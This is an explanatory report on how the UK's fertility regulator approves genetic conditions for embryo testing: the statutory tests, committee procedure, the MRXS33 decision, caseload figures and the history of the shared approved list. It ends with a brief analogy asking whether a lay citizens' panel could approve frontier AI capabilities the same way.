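# How the UK approves genetic conditions for embryo testing, and whether AI capabilities could be approved the same way

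## Embryo testing, its regulator and the question about AI

Embryo testing is the genetic examination of an embryo created by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), before anyone decides whether to transfer it to a womb. People with a serious inherited disease in the family use it to have a child without that disease. In the United Kingdom, clinics may test embryos only for purposes that Parliament has written into law. If the purpose is to avoid an inherited disease, a public regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), must also have approved that disease for testing. The approved list, published on the HFEA's *Approved PGT-M and PTT conditions* page, covers over 2,000 conditions. Most members of the HFEA are neither doctors nor embryologists, so the scheme is an example of lay people giving permission for a technical practice, one category at a time. Whether a lay panel could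 approve the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the same way depends on how the HFEA's scheme works.

### How a clinic tests an embryo

The test for single-gene diseases is called preimplantation genetic testing for monogenic disorders (PGT-M), or preimplantation genetic diagnosis in older documents. According to the HFEA's *Pre-implantation genetic testing for monogenic disorders (PGT-M)*, couples who want it must go through IVF even if they have no trouble conceiving, because the laboratory has to examine the embryo outside the body. Geneticists must also know beforehand which genetic change causes the disease in that family.

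Clinic staff fertilise the eggs and let the embryos grow for five to seven days. By then an embryo is a blastocyst, a ball of about 100 to 150 cells according to Genetic Alliance UK's *Pre-implantation genetic testing*. An embryologist removes a few cells from the outer layer, which would go on to form the placenta. Synnovis' *Pre-implantation Genetic Testing for Monogenic Disorders (PGT-M)*, which describes the work of a London testing laboratory, puts the usual sample at about 5 to 10 cells. The clinic then freezes the embryos while the laboratory tests the DNA, according to patient information from the Genomics Education Programme (2026), an NHS training body. The clinic transfers only embryos without the disease-causing change to the womb.

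The test result can be wrong for two reasons, according to the Genomics Education Programme's *Preimplantation genetic testing*. The cells of one embryo may differ genetically, so the sampled cells may not represent the rest, and the test may detect only one of the two copies of a gene that the embryo has inherited. Treatment can also fail. About a third of women have a successful pregnancy after each cycle, and sometimes every embryo carries the disease.

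Several terms from genetics recur in the law. A single-gene disorder is a disease that a change in one gene is enough to cause. A chromosome abnormality is a larger change, affecting the long packages of DNA on which genes sit. According to *Genetic Disorders*, from the US public health agency CDC, a person can have too many or too few chromosomes, or part of one can be missing, extra or in the wrong place. Most chromosomal conditions arise for the first time in the child, according to the Genomics Education Programme's *Chromosomal conditions*, but a healthy parent can carry a balanced rearrangement, with no genetic material lost or gained, that becomes unbalanced in a child.

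The third term, penetrance, is the share of people with a gene variant who develop the associated condition. A glossary from the Genomics Education Programme gives it as 100% for Huntington disease, a fatal degeneration of the brain, and more than 90% for some variants that cause inherited high cholesterol. For variants in BRCA2, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer, it can be as low as 47%, depending on the population. A test can therefore show that an embryo carries a BRCA2 variant, but not whether the resulting person would develop cancer. Deciding how low a penetrance to accept is one of the harder judgments for a regulator in this scheme.

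### The regulator

The first child conceived by IVF was born in July 1978. Four years later the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend a policy on the new techniques. Its sixteen members included doctors, scientists, lawyers, social workers and a theologian. The committee's report, published by the Department of Health & Social Security as *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), is usually called the Warnock report.

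The committee wanted doctors to keep the final say on whether a treatment was likely to succeed. But it thought society at large should set the limits within which doctors and scientists worked, because those limits were a moral matter. It therefore recommended an independent licensing authority, with access to expert advice, that was "not exclusively, or even primarily, a medical or scientific body". The authority should have substantial lay representation and a lay chair. The committee said little about embryo testing itself. It described embryo biopsy as a possible future technique and doubted that it would become feasible "for some considerable time".

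Parliament created the HFEA through the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, which came into force in August 1991. A later UK government paper described the Act as the world's first regulatory framework for IVF and human embryo research. According to the HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* (2023), Parliament has updated the Act only once, in 2008. That update matters more for embryo testing than the original Act because it put the permitted purposes of testing into the statute, with effect from 1 October 2009. Before then, the HFEA had approved tests without a statutory code.

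The Act also guarantees a lay majority. Under *Schedule 1 The Authority*, the health secretary appoints all the members, and must choose a chair and deputy chair who have never been doctors, worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or commissioned or funded research on them. People with any of these backgrounds must make up at least a third, but fewer than half, of the other members. Nine lay members and four professional members attended the March 2026 meeting, according to the minutes in the HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026) papers.

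The HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) define "lay" narrowly, using the same three exclusions, so a lawyer or philosopher who has spent a career writing about fertility treatment still counts as a lay member. The HFEA delegates decisions about individual conditions to its Statutory Approvals Committee, and the number of lay members does not by itself show how much they shape those decisions.

### What the Act permits

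The rules on testing are in Schedule 2 of the Act, in a paragraph numbered 1ZA. A clinic needs a licence that covers embryo testing, and no licence can authorise a test except for one or more of five purposes:

- **1(a):** to find out whether the embryo has an abnormality that may affect its capacity to result in a live birth.
- **1(b):** where there is a particular risk that the embryo has an abnormality of a gene, a chromosome or the mitochondria (the energy-producing parts of a cell, which carry some DNA of their own), to find out whether it has that abnormality or any other.
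- **1(c):** where there is a particular risk of a serious condition that affects only one sex, or one sex significantly more than the other, to find out the embryo's sex.
- **1(d):** where an existing child has a serious illness that cord blood, bone marrow or other tissue could treat, to find out whether the new child's tissue would match.
- **1(e):** where there is doubt about whose eggs or sperm produced the embryo, to settle it.

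According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* (2008), purpose 1(a) could cover testing for an abnormal number of chromosomes likely to cause a miscarriage. Purpose 1(c) could cover Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease linked to the sex chromosomes. It could also cover the case of a mother with breast cancer and a strong family history of it who does not want to pass the condition on to a daughter. Choosing an embryo's sex is otherwise illegal. A clinic also may not prefer an embryo known to have an abnormality that carries a significant risk of a serious condition over one not known to have such an abnormality.

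The approved list belongs mainly to purpose 1(b), for which the Act adds a test of likelihood and severity. Before the HFEA approves an abnormality for testing, it has to find a "significant risk" that people who have it will be born with or later develop a serious physical or mental disability, illness or other medical condition. An abnormality that always causes a trivial condition fails the test, and so does one that causes a terrible condition in a negligible share of the people who have it. The paragraph of the Act that sets this test doesn't define "significant" or "serious", and gives no percentage for the HFEA to apply.

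"Significant risk" is easy to confuse with the "particular risk" that opens purpose 1(b), but the two phrases refer to different probabilities. Particular risk is the raised chance that this couple's embryos carry the abnormality. The explanatory notes suggest that a family history of the disease might be evidence of it. Significant risk takes the abnormality as given, and is the chance that a person who has it will become seriously ill or disabled. For a single-gene disorder that second figure is close to penetrance. Multiplying the two gives the chance that an untested embryo, if it led to a birth, would lead to an affected person:

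chance of an affected child = chance that the embryo carries the variant × penetrance

Suppose one parent carries a single copy of the Huntington variant. Each embryo has a 1 in 2 chance of inheriting it, and everyone who inherits it develops the disease, so the combined risk is 50%. If a parent instead carries a BRCA2 variant, each embryo again has a 1 in 2 chance of inheriting it, but penetrance is 47%, so the combined risk is about 24%. The two families have the same particular risk, that an embryo inherits the variant, and differ only in the significant risk, that a person who inherits it develops the disease.

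The HFEA does not always keep particular risk and significant risk apart. Its code of practice advises clinics to use PGT-M only when the embryo itself is at "significant risk" of having a serious genetic condition, which sounds more like particular risk. In the papers for its May 2026 meeting, HFEA staff wrote that the significance of the risk from an additional abnormality depends partly on factors specific to the patient. The Act refers to "a person with the abnormality", which on a natural reading means any such person. That reading suits a list of approved conditions better, because a committee can answer the question once for everybody only if the answer does not change much from family to family.

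### Three ways of giving permission

Regulators can permit a practice in at least three ways, and the differences between them matter for everything that follows.

A general rule is a criterion fixed in advance that people apply to themselves, subject to inspection. Drivers, for example, follow a speed limit without asking permission before each journey, but the police may check their speed. Case-by-case approval is a separate official decision for each use. Someone who wants to build a house applies for planning permission, and the council considers that house on that plot. Category approval is one decision about a class of uses, after which qualified parties may act within the class without further sign-off. Film classification works roughly this way. The board gives a film an age rating once, and cinemas can then show it to audiences of that age without going back to the board for each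 screening.

The embryo-testing rules use all three approaches. A general rule covers purposes 1(a) and 1(e), where clinics judge for themselves whether a test qualifies and HFEA inspectors can review what they did. In May 2026 staff proposed that clinics should record their reasons for using 1(e), and for the less common tests under 1(a). Tissue matching under 1(d) needs case-by-case approval, so the Statutory Approvals Committee makes a new decision for every patient. Purpose 1(b) works by category. The committee approves a condition, and any clinic with the right licence may then test for it in any family at particular risk.

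The approved list therefore combines a general rule with case-by-case decisions. Parliament set the rule, a "significant risk" of a "serious" condition, and the HFEA, rather than each clinic, decides whether a named condition meets it, one condition at a time. Each decision then applies to every later family. It is far more precise than the statute, since a clinic can look up a named disease much more easily than it can work out what "serious" means. The clinic must still establish that each couple's embryos are at particular risk.

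The idea of combining general guidance with case-by-case decisions is older than embryo testing. The Warnock report recommended that the new authority publish general guidance on what kinds of embryo research it found acceptable, and also license each project separately. The committee evidently did not expect guidance alone to be enough, and did not want the authority to assess every application from scratch.

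### Frontier AI and a lay panel

The discussion of AI that follows is this report's own analysis by analogy and does not describe a published proposal. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train them using very large amounts of data and computing power, and a single model can write software, answer medical questions or search a computer network for weaknesses. An AI capability is a kind of task that such a model can perform, as measured by a stated test under stated conditions. The definition includes the conditions because a model that fails a task with one attempt and no tools may succeed with a hundred attempts and internet access. A sortition panel is a body of citizens chosen by stratified lottery, a random draw adjusted so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and region. Its members hear evidence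 from experts, deliberate, and then decide or advise. They would be lay people in a stronger sense than the HFEA's lay members, whom a minister selects.

Such a panel, if it had authority over frontier AI, would have to choose among the same forms of permission. It could set criteria in advance, such as a ban on releasing any model that gives a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon, and leave developers to test their own models against them. That would take little of the panel's time, but companies with money at stake would decide what counts as "substantial". It could rule on each model or each use separately, with the facts in front of it, but citizens with jobs and families would have to come back for each new version. Or it could approve capabilities one at a time and let any qualified developer act within the approved class. Lay members are well placed to decide which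 risks are worth running, but without technical training they would struggle to check whether a particular system meets a technical standard, so it matters a lot which of those jobs the form of permission gives them.

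## How a genetic condition is approved and what clinics may then do

A clinic applies to the HFEA to test for a condition that is not yet on the approved list. The Statutory Approvals Committee, which meets monthly, then decides whether to add it.

A decision from 2023 shows most of the steps. A clinic called TFP Oxford Fertility wanted to test embryos for a rare disorder, MRXS33 (Intellectual Developmental Disorder, X-Linked, Syndromic 33). The committee considered the disorder on 28 February, and its reasons are in the minutes, the HFEA's *Statutory Approvals Committee* (2023). An altered copy of TAF1, a gene on the X chromosome, causes the disorder. Women have two X chromosomes, so a woman with one altered copy usually stays healthy because her other copy works. Men have only one, so a boy who inherits the altered copy has the disorder. Affected boys develop late, have severe intellectual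 disability and need care all their lives. Heart defects are common and can kill them early.

### The papers and the advisers

The clinic described the condition in its application form, and an independent peer reviewer described it separately. The committee saw the review with some details removed and checked that the two accounts agreed. HFEA staff added a summary. Genetic Alliance UK, a charity for people with genetic conditions, supplied a statement on how the condition affects patients, their families and their carers.

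The committee also had the minutes of nine earlier decisions, made between 2014 and 2022. Eight concerned other forms of X-linked intellectual disability, and the ninth concerned Aarskog-Scott syndrome, another X-linked condition. The minutes for MRXS33 don't record how the members used these decisions. But the Act doesn't define "serious", so past decisions are one of the few things that can help a committee treat similar conditions alike as its members change. They work rather like court precedents, although nothing in the minutes suggests that they bind the committee.

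Five members made the decision, and two advisers attended. The specialist adviser, Dr Alan Fryer, confirmed that the papers described the condition correctly, and a lawyer from Blake Morgan acted as legal adviser. Two years later, the HFEA's *Statutory Approvals Committee* (2025) minutes for an application from a clinic in Exeter again list five members, a specialist adviser and a legal adviser. However, only four members sat in October 2024, and three are enough for a valid meeting.

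### The decision tree

The committee works through a flow chart that it calls its decision tree. The questions below come from the HFEA's *PGT-M* chart for new conditions, and the answers for MRXS33 come from the 2023 minutes.

1. **Is the condition already on the list?** If it is, the clinic needs no new decision. MRXS33 was not on the list. The committee also noted that the Oxford clinic had the right licence, had experience of PGT-M, and had already sent the HFEA its general patient information and consent forms.
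2. **Which permitted purpose would the test serve?** The clinic proposed purpose 1(b). The chart has separate branches for the other purposes that a clinic might put forward.
3. **Is there a particular risk that the embryo has the abnormality?** The committee noted that a woman who carries the altered gene has a 50% chance of passing it on in each pregnancy.
4. **Would an affected person have a serious disability, illness or other medical condition?** The committee pointed to severe intellectual disability, lifelong dependence on carers, and possible seizures, behavioural difficulties and loss of mobility. It also considered the emotional, psychological and physical effects on patients and their families.
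5. **Is there a significant risk that a person with the abnormality will develop that condition?** The committee noted that penetrance appeared to be 100% in males.

For sex testing under purpose 1(c), the members must also check that the condition is linked to sex in the way the Act requires. They can then authorise the test, refuse it, or adjourn and ask for more information. According to the chart, they must explain their reasoning on risk and seriousness, give their view of any staff recommendation, and state exactly what to add to the list.

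The figures for MRXS33 fit the formula for combined risk. Half of a carrier's embryos inherit the altered gene, and about half of those are male, so about a quarter of her untested embryos would be affected boys if born. The share of affected children is slightly higher because a small number of female carriers have some features of the disorder.

A list is possible because of how the committee treats particular risk. The chart explains "particular risk" as "mode of inheritance", so members can assess it from how the disease passes through families, without examining the couple who prompted the application. They establish that couples of a certain kind (here, those in which the woman carries an altered TAF1 gene) are at raised risk, and leave clinics to identify those couples.

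The committee judges how serious a condition is by its worst symptoms rather than its typical ones. This makes little difference for MRXS33, which is severe in nearly every affected boy, but it matters more for diseases that doctors can treat. In another set of HFEA minutes, the committee considered 3-methylcrotonyl-CoA carboxylase 2 deficiency, a metabolic disorder. It reasoned that the condition could be life-threatening in the worst case and that, without treatment, it might lead to developmental delay, seizures and coma. The committee might well have decided differently if it had considered the typical patient under good medical care. Judging by the worst case gives every family the same answer, but it also lets more conditions onto the list.

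The formal finding on MRXS33 left out mental disability, although the Act covers it and intellectual disability was the main feature of the disorder. The committee found a significant risk of "a serious physical disability, a serious illness, or any other serious medical condition". The omission looks like a slip in standard wording and seems very unlikely to have affected the result. The committee's reasons for considering a condition serious appear in the paragraphs before the formal finding, where the members discuss the disease itself.

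### Approving similar conditions together

The committee approved 32 conditions that day, although the clinic had applied for only one, MRXS33. The peer reviewer had asked the committee to consider 31 others, all forms of X-linked intellectual disability or closely related syndromes. The committee treated these as a group and compared them with MRXS33. All 31 pass from mother to son in the same way as MRXS33 and cause intellectual disability that appears in childhood. In most of them, the disability is at least as severe as in MRXS33.

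The committee hesitated over two of the 31 conditions, the Siderius type of X-linked intellectual disability and MRXS16, because their symptoms are slightly milder than those of MRXS33. The specialist adviser said that both involve significant learning disability, which may affect quality of life, and the committee approved them with the others.

The committee routinely approves conditions in groups. According to a staff paper for the HFEA's March 2026 meeting, it frequently considers similar conditions on its expert adviser's recommendation, so one application may add several entries to the list. A clinic can also include related conditions in a single application. In October 2024, according to the HFEA's *Statutory Approvals Committee* (2024) minutes, a London clinic applied for two disorders of sex development and a form of adrenal insufficiency together. All three can result from changes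 in one gene, NR5A1.

The practice saves a lot of work. Without it, 31 clinics might each have had to apply separately for a rare disorder, and 31 families might have had to wait. It is also fair in that a family doesn't need a clinic to have applied for its exact syndrome when a nearly identical one is already on the list.

However, each extra condition gets less scrutiny. The minutes describe MRXS33 in some detail, but give the reasons for the other 31 in a few shared paragraphs. The Genetic Alliance UK statement, as the minutes describe it, concerned the condition in the application, so the committee apparently approved the rest without similar evidence from patients and families. It also relied heavily on two experts, one who had proposed the group and another who had settled the doubt about the milder conditions. This seems reasonable for disorders that are nearly alike, but less so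 if the group contained a condition that was serious only in unusual cases, because the shared reasons would tend to hide the difference.

### The minutes and the entry on the list

The chair signed the MRXS33 minutes on 20 March 2023, just under three weeks after the meeting. HFEA staff aim to finalise this committee's minutes within 20 working days. The HFEA publishes the minutes, so anyone can read why the committee approved a condition, although the application form and the peer review are separate documents.

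The condition then goes onto the list with its number in Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man (OMIM), a catalogue of human genes and genetic disorders. MRXS33, for example, is entry 300966. On its *PGT-M conditions* page, the HFEA advises searching by number because many conditions have several names and the number is less likely to change. The page also covers conditions waiting for a decision. The HFEA warns that the committee has not necessarily refused a condition that is missing, since perhaps no clinic has ever applied for it.

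One catalogue entry can evidently cover two named conditions. The minutes list MRXS16, one of the two milder conditions in the 2023 group, under number 305400, which also belongs to Aarskog-Scott syndrome, the subject of one of the nine earlier decisions. Some newly described disorders have no entry. The HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority meeting on 11 March 2026* (2026) record that Frances Flinter, who chairs the committee, told HFEA members that the committee asks the relevant research bodies for advice in such cases.

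An approval under purpose 1(b) does not always lead to permission for everyone. For MRXS33, HFEA staff had asked the committee to consider the condition for the list, and the members agreed to consider the application "on this basis". They can also limit an approval to the patients in front of them:

- In January 2026 they approved testing for an inherited kidney cancer associated with the gene UBE2QL1, but for the applicant patient only.
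- In February they placed the same limit on a syndrome of short stature and unusual facial and skeletal features, according to the HFEA's *Authority papers* (2026).
- In May they approved a disorder related to the gene ITSN1 for one family.

The committee's lists of outcomes do not give the reasons for these limits. Two of the three disorders had no OMIM number, which suggests that members may hesitate to approve a newly described disease for everybody. That can't be the whole explanation, because the short-stature syndrome had a number, and in January 2026 the committee gave general approval to a neurodevelopmental disorder without one. The regulator approves by category but has found it useful to keep the option of deciding for a single family.

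### What clinics must do after approval

Approval allows clinics to test for a condition, but it does not require any clinic to offer the test, and it does not settle whether a particular couple should have it. The clinic has several duties in each case.

A clinic must hold a licence that covers embryo testing. At the end of 2025, 66 of the 134 centres with an HFEA licence were licensed for it.

The clinic must also be satisfied that the couple's embryos are at particular risk. For MRXS33, that means evidence that the woman carries an altered copy of TAF1. For a recessive disease such as cystic fibrosis, which a child develops only after inheriting an altered copy of the gene from each parent, it normally means evidence about both partners. The committee does not look at these results. The clinic judges each couple's risk, and the only official decision about their disease may be several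 years old by the time they come forward.

The HFEA's code of practice requires clinic staff to discuss the seriousness of the condition with the people who want treatment, even though the committee has already found it serious. The discussion is still useful because the committee's finding concerns the worst form of the disease, and couples have different experiences of it. Some have cared for a severely affected relative, while others learned about the condition from a carrier test and have never met anyone who has it. The discussion gives them a chance to decide whether they want to go through IVF and testing to avoid the condition.

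The HFEA then holds clinics to the list through two licence conditions. The HFEA's *Draft Code of Practice 9th edition* lists licence conditions among the mandatory requirements, alongside extracts from the Act, so they carry more weight than advice. Condition T88 bars a clinic from transferring an embryo after a test that gives genetic information about it, unless the HFEA has expressly authorised the test. Under condition T89, clinics may test embryos only for genetic conditions that the HFEA has authorised.

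T88 is effective because it governs the transfer of the embryo, which has to happen in the clinic. A rule that applied only to the laboratory work would be easy to avoid by sending cells or data abroad. UK clinics may not use PGT-P, a test that combines the small effects of many genes into a score. *Why PGT-P is not lawful in the UK*, the HFEA's article for the Progress Educational Trust, relies on T88 to explain that a clinic cannot lawfully choose embryos using these scores even if a company in another country calculated them.

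HFEA inspectors visit every licensed clinic at least once every two years, as the law requires. They made 11 additional inspections in 2025/26 in response to whistleblowers, complaints or other concerns, according to papers for the HFEA's July 2026 meeting. If a clinic breaks the rules, the HFEA can add conditions to its licence, suspend or revoke it, or refuse to grant one. These are its only formal sanctions, and according to the staff paper from March 2026, they do not form a proportionate range. The HFEA often responds to a poor inspection with more inspections. It suspended one clinic's licence for five months in 2024 and suspended or revoked none in 2025.

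It is less clear how closely anyone checks clinics' judgements about particular risk. At the May 2026 meeting, members accepted the staff proposal on recording reasons under purposes 1(a) and 1(e). The HFEA's head of policy said the same rule need not apply to purpose 1(b), because the committee's approval already recorded the reason. That approval records why the disease is serious enough for embryo testing, but not whether a particular couple is at risk. The 2023 minutes on MRXS33, for example, cannot show that a woman who visits a clinic in 2026 carries an altered TAF1 gene. The evidence for that would presumably be in the clinic's patient records, which inspectors could ask to see. Members also agreed that clinics should record their reasons when they test for additional conditions under 1(b).

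### How many conditions the committee approves

The committee considered 57 PGT-M items in 2025 and approved 55 of them (96%), according to the staff paper from March 2026. One application that failed, in December, was for CNSHA1, an inherited anaemia in which red blood cells break down too early. The approvals added 111 conditions to the list, bringing the total to 2,001 by the end of the year. The MRXS33 decision alone had added 32, more than a quarter as many as the whole of 2025.

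The committee approves 96% of applications, so it rarely stops a test that a clinic has formally asked for. This rate doesn't show how strict the committee is, because it decides only on what clinics send it. Clinics have little reason to spend time on an application that is likely to fail, and they can read the minutes of earlier decisions before they apply. Even a strict committee would have a high approval rate if clinics could predict its decisions. Any restraint the scheme imposes must therefore come mostly from applications that clinics never make, which nobody counts.

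Few clinics apply. The 57 items that the committee considered that year came from 12 of the 66 centres licensed to test embryos, and 49 of those items came from the five centres with contracts to provide PGT-M for the National Health Service in England. The 54 centres that submitted none of the items also gained permission to test for the conditions that the committee added to the list.

In May 2026 the HFEA's chief executive told members that applications for embryo testing had risen 87%, from 45 in the financial year 2024/25 to 84 in 2025/26. The number of PGT-M items before the committee rose only 16%, from 49 in calendar year 2024 to 57 in 2025. Both counts can be right. The financial year runs from April to March, and its figure appears to count applications when they arrive, while the calendar-year figure counts items when the committee considers them.

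The delay between an application's arrival and the decision on it helps explain why the two totals differ. The HFEA aims to process PGT-M applications in an average of 60 working days, or about twelve weeks, and its monthly averages between June 2025 and May 2026 ranged from 53 to 67. It received 35 applications between December 2025 and March 2026, according to its monthly figures. All 35 count towards the financial-year total of 84, but with a wait of about three months, nearly all must have reached the committee in 2026, too late for the calendar-year total of 57.

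The timing of a large surge in May 2025 also inflates the growth in the financial-year figures. Staff reported the surge and said that applications in most other months of that year were close to 2024 levels. Judging by the monthly figures, about 19 applications arrived in April and May 2025, compared with six in the same months of 2026. It is too early to say that demand has nearly doubled permanently.

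Applications may still grow somewhat. The HFEA's *Minutes of Authority meeting* (2025) record Flinter telling members in September 2025 that clinics once used PGT-M only for the more common genetic disorders, such as Huntington disease and cystic fibrosis. She said advances in genomics now allow doctors to diagnose more complex disorders. She added that more people are taking carrier tests before treatment, which could also lead to more applications. In March 2026 she described the conditions reaching the committee as increasingly rare.

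### The committee's workload

Besides approving conditions for testing, the committee dealt in 2025 with 25 requests to import or export eggs, sperm or embryos outside the usual rules, and five cases of mitochondrial donation, a treatment that replaces a woman's faulty mitochondria with those of a donor. The number of items it handled rose from 70 in 2024 to 87 in 2025. Staff reported that members had found the workload a strain but were still getting through their agendas comfortably within the time allowed, and gave the HFEA three options for relieving the pressure.

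One was to hand the simpler import and export requests to the Executive Licensing Panel, which consists of HFEA staff sitting in groups of three. The paper argued that many of these requests were straightforward and that the committee had already set clear precedents for the common ones, but said the change would not save much time.

Another option was to bring in extra committee members from outside the HFEA's board. Each member was expected to attend six meetings a year, and the extra members could have cut that to about four, but the HFEA would have had to recruit, train and pay them. Staff also raised the idea of sending four members to each meeting instead of five, but with a quorum of three, two absences would then stop a meeting.

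The most ambitious option was a "root and branch" review of how the HFEA approves conditions for PGT-M, which might have led to more radical changes. Staff said this would be a significant piece of work and that the 2026/27 business plan did not provide for it.

In March 2026, members chose to transfer simple import and export requests, and the change took effect on 1 June. They rejected outside members. They thought the committee's mix of lay and professional people worked well, six meetings a year was not onerous, and it was valuable for the HFEA's own members to take these decisions. They decided that a full review was not yet necessary but kept the option open.

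## The case for approving a condition once for all clinics

The approved list replaced a system in which every clinic needed its own permission to test for each disease. The HFEA ended that system in two steps, in 2005 and 2009. The old system's problems are the best argument for the list.

### From clinic licences to a shared list

In August 1999 the HFEA (1999) told clinics that an annex to each clinic's licence would list every disorder the clinic could test for. A clinic had to apply to add a disorder, even if another clinic already tested for it. Under the rules in the HFEA's *Chair's letter* on embryo testing, it also had to apply for each new test. To check one embryo for two conditions, it needed further approval for the combination, even if it already had permission for each test.

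Clinicians found this slow. The Progress Educational Trust's *Licensing PGD a step in the right direction* reported their complaints in January 2005, when eight UK clinics had a licence to test embryos. A clinic could spend three to twelve months preparing an application, and some clinicians said the HFEA then took up to six months to consider it. A couple might therefore wait 18 months before starting treatment, which was too long for many patients, particularly women over 37.

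The commentary also criticised the requirement for clinics to get a separate licence for each translocation (a rearrangement in which a piece of one chromosome attaches to another, or two chromosomes swap pieces). Laboratories use the same techniques to look for all of the countless different translocations.

The trust, a charity for people affected by infertility and genetic conditions, was arguing for lighter regulation, and its figure of 18 months adds the longest preparation time to the longest decision time. Some of the preparation was presumably laboratory work that clinics had to do anyway. But even a short official delay is hard to justify if the regulator has already approved the same test for another clinic.

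The HFEA announced a change on 19 January 2005. According to Pincock, in *UK speeding genetic diagnosis*, its chair, Suzi Leather, said "it should be straightforward for those clinics with a proven track record" to test for any condition already approved. The details followed in August, in the HFEA's *Regulation of Preimplantation Testing* (2005), a letter in which Leather promised to "cut down bureaucracy and speed up the approval process". HFEA staff could now approve an application without sending it to a licence committee if it met three criteria:

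- The clinic had proven expertise in taking cells from embryos.
- The HFEA had already recognised the laboratory that would do the genetic testing.
- The HFEA had already licensed the disorder.

Clinics with permission to test for one chromosome rearrangement no longer had to ask to test for others. The committee still considered disorders that were new to the HFEA, clinics that were new to embryo testing, and all tissue typing.

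The old annexes had mixed up whether a disease is serious enough to justify testing embryos with whether a clinic can carry out the test properly. Only the second question depends on the clinic. From 2005 the committee judged each disease once, and staff checked the competence of each clinic that wanted to test for it. But clinics still had to send in a form for every disease.

That requirement ended in October 2009, when the amended Act took effect and any clinic licensed for embryo testing could test for any approved condition. The legal scholar Emily Jackson (2010), in *Preimplantation genetic diagnosis*, described the new arrangements to the German Ethics Council. When the committee approved a condition, the HFEA put it on its website and emailed every licensed clinic. A clinic only had to notify the HFEA the first time it tested for a listed condition. Applications no longer had to concern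 a specific family, although clinics usually still had one in mind.

The HFEA later took the same approach to laboratory techniques. In July 2011 it told clinics that from October they would need to apply only for processes new to the UK (HFEA, 2011). Any licensed clinic could use a process on the HFEA's list after giving notice. This suggests the HFEA was satisfied with how the list of diseases was working, though the safety of a technique is more technical than the seriousness of a disease.

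### What families and the public gain

The most obvious benefit of approving a condition once is that it saves time. According to *How can I access preimplantation genetic diagnosis?*, a patient guide from Genetic Alliance UK, the committee considers conditions when couples ask for testing. Once it approves a condition, later couples with the same disease do not have to wait for a decision. The HFEA's target is about twelve weeks, so if ten couples with one disease each needed a decision, they would wait a total of about 120 weeks. With the list, only the first couple waits, so the total is about twelve weeks.

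The list also treats couples more equally. Under the old system, a couple's access to a test depended on whether their clinic had applied for it. Now every clinic with the right licence can test for the same conditions. Some couples may still be unable to get treatment, because approval doesn't oblige the NHS to pay for it. Around the time of the 2009 reform, NHS practitioners writing for the Progress Educational Trust called HFEA approval "only the beginning of the long road" for patients. They had found that NHS regions took inconsistent approaches to embryo testing and often misunderstood it.

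Another advantage is that the HFEA can give its reasons in public. In September 2009 it agreed to publish the complete list, and its *Annual Report and Accounts 2009/10* (2010) listed licensed conditions in an appendix. At the time of Jackson's talk, it also published a plain-language summary of each application so that anyone could comment before the committee decided. Whether a disease is serious enough to justify choosing between embryos is a moral judgement, and people who have the disease may disagree with the HFEA's decision. They can challenge it more easily if they can see which diseases the HFEA has approved and why.

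The Christian Institute, a campaign group, has used the list to challenge particular approvals. It objected to thalassaemia, a blood disorder, because Pete Sampras had it and won Wimbledon seven times. It also objected to Marfan syndrome, which Abraham Lincoln may have had. The Sampras example is weak, since people with the most severe forms of thalassaemia need regular blood transfusions for life. But the group could name the decisions it opposed, and the HFEA could answer by pointing to the severe forms. If the HFEA decided separately for each family, its reasons would often depend on medical and personal details that it could not publish.

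The list helps to protect privacy for the same reason. A decision that involves a particular family can make them recognisable. In the *Licence Committee Meeting* minutes on beta-hydroxyisobutyryl-CoA hydrolase deficiency, a metabolic disorder, the HFEA's committee recorded that the patients' son was only the second confirmed case. A specialist who had read about the case, or a neighbour who knew the diagnosis, might have recognised the family. For a more common disease, an entry on the list reveals nothing about the couple whose clinic applied.

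The committee's time is also limited. According to the HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority meeting on 25 September 2025* (2025), a director told members that there was no opportunity to add to the committee's monthly meetings. Jackson reported that 182 patients had embryo testing in 2008. If the committee had to decide separately for that many patients each year, it would face about 15 decisions at every meeting, compared with an average of about seven items of all kinds in 2025. Most of the extra decisions would concern diseases it had already considered, leaving less time for new ones.

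### When deciding in advance is cheaper

The American legal scholar Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explained when it is worth settling a legal question in advance. He called a law a "rule" if officials work out its content before people act, as with a speed limit of 70 miles an hour. He called it a "standard" if they work out its content afterwards, as with a ban on dangerous driving, which a court has to interpret in each case. Rules usually take more work to create, because somebody has to study the problem first. Standards usually take more work to use, because everyone who has to obey or enforce them must work out what they require. Making a rule therefore saves work overall if the same situation comes up often, but most of the work of making it may be wasted if the situation hardly ever comes up.

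In Kaplow's terms, the Act's test of a "serious" condition is a standard, and each entry on the approved list turns part of it into a rule. Kaplow was mainly concerned with courts that judge what people have already done, whereas a regulator reviewing families one at a time would decide before treatment. But the costs compare in the same way. Let A be the cost of approving a condition for everyone, R the cost of reviewing one family, and n the number of families who use the entry. The list is cheaper when:

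A < n × R, or equivalently n > A/R

Suppose, for illustration, that an approval takes 30 hours of officials' time and a family review takes 10. A/R is then 3, so the two methods take the same time for three families, and the list takes less from the fourth onwards.

| Families who use the entry | Approving the condition once | Reviewing each family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 hours | 10 hours |
| 3 | 30 hours | 30 hours |
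| 10 | 30 hours | 100 hours |
| 50 | 30 hours | 500 hours |

The clinic has to check each couple's genetic risk under either method, so this check does not affect the comparison. The table somewhat overstates the savings for common diseases, because officials who had reviewed one family could reuse much of the work for the next. On the other hand, it leaves out the time families spend waiting.

Jackson said in 2010 that the HFEA received about two applications for new conditions a month, or 24 a year. The HFEA's treatment figures show 182 patients in 2008, or about seven and a half for every application. At those rates, the list would save official work unless approving a condition took more than about seven and a half times as much work as reviewing a family, which seems unlikely. The calculation is approximate because the two figures come from different years and some of the patients may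 have had tests for chromosome rearrangements, which did not need separate approvals.

Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out how it applies to them. A doctor can look up a disease on the list during a couple's first appointment. If the HFEA reviewed each family's case, the doctor would have to guess what it would decide, and might discourage a couple who would have received permission.

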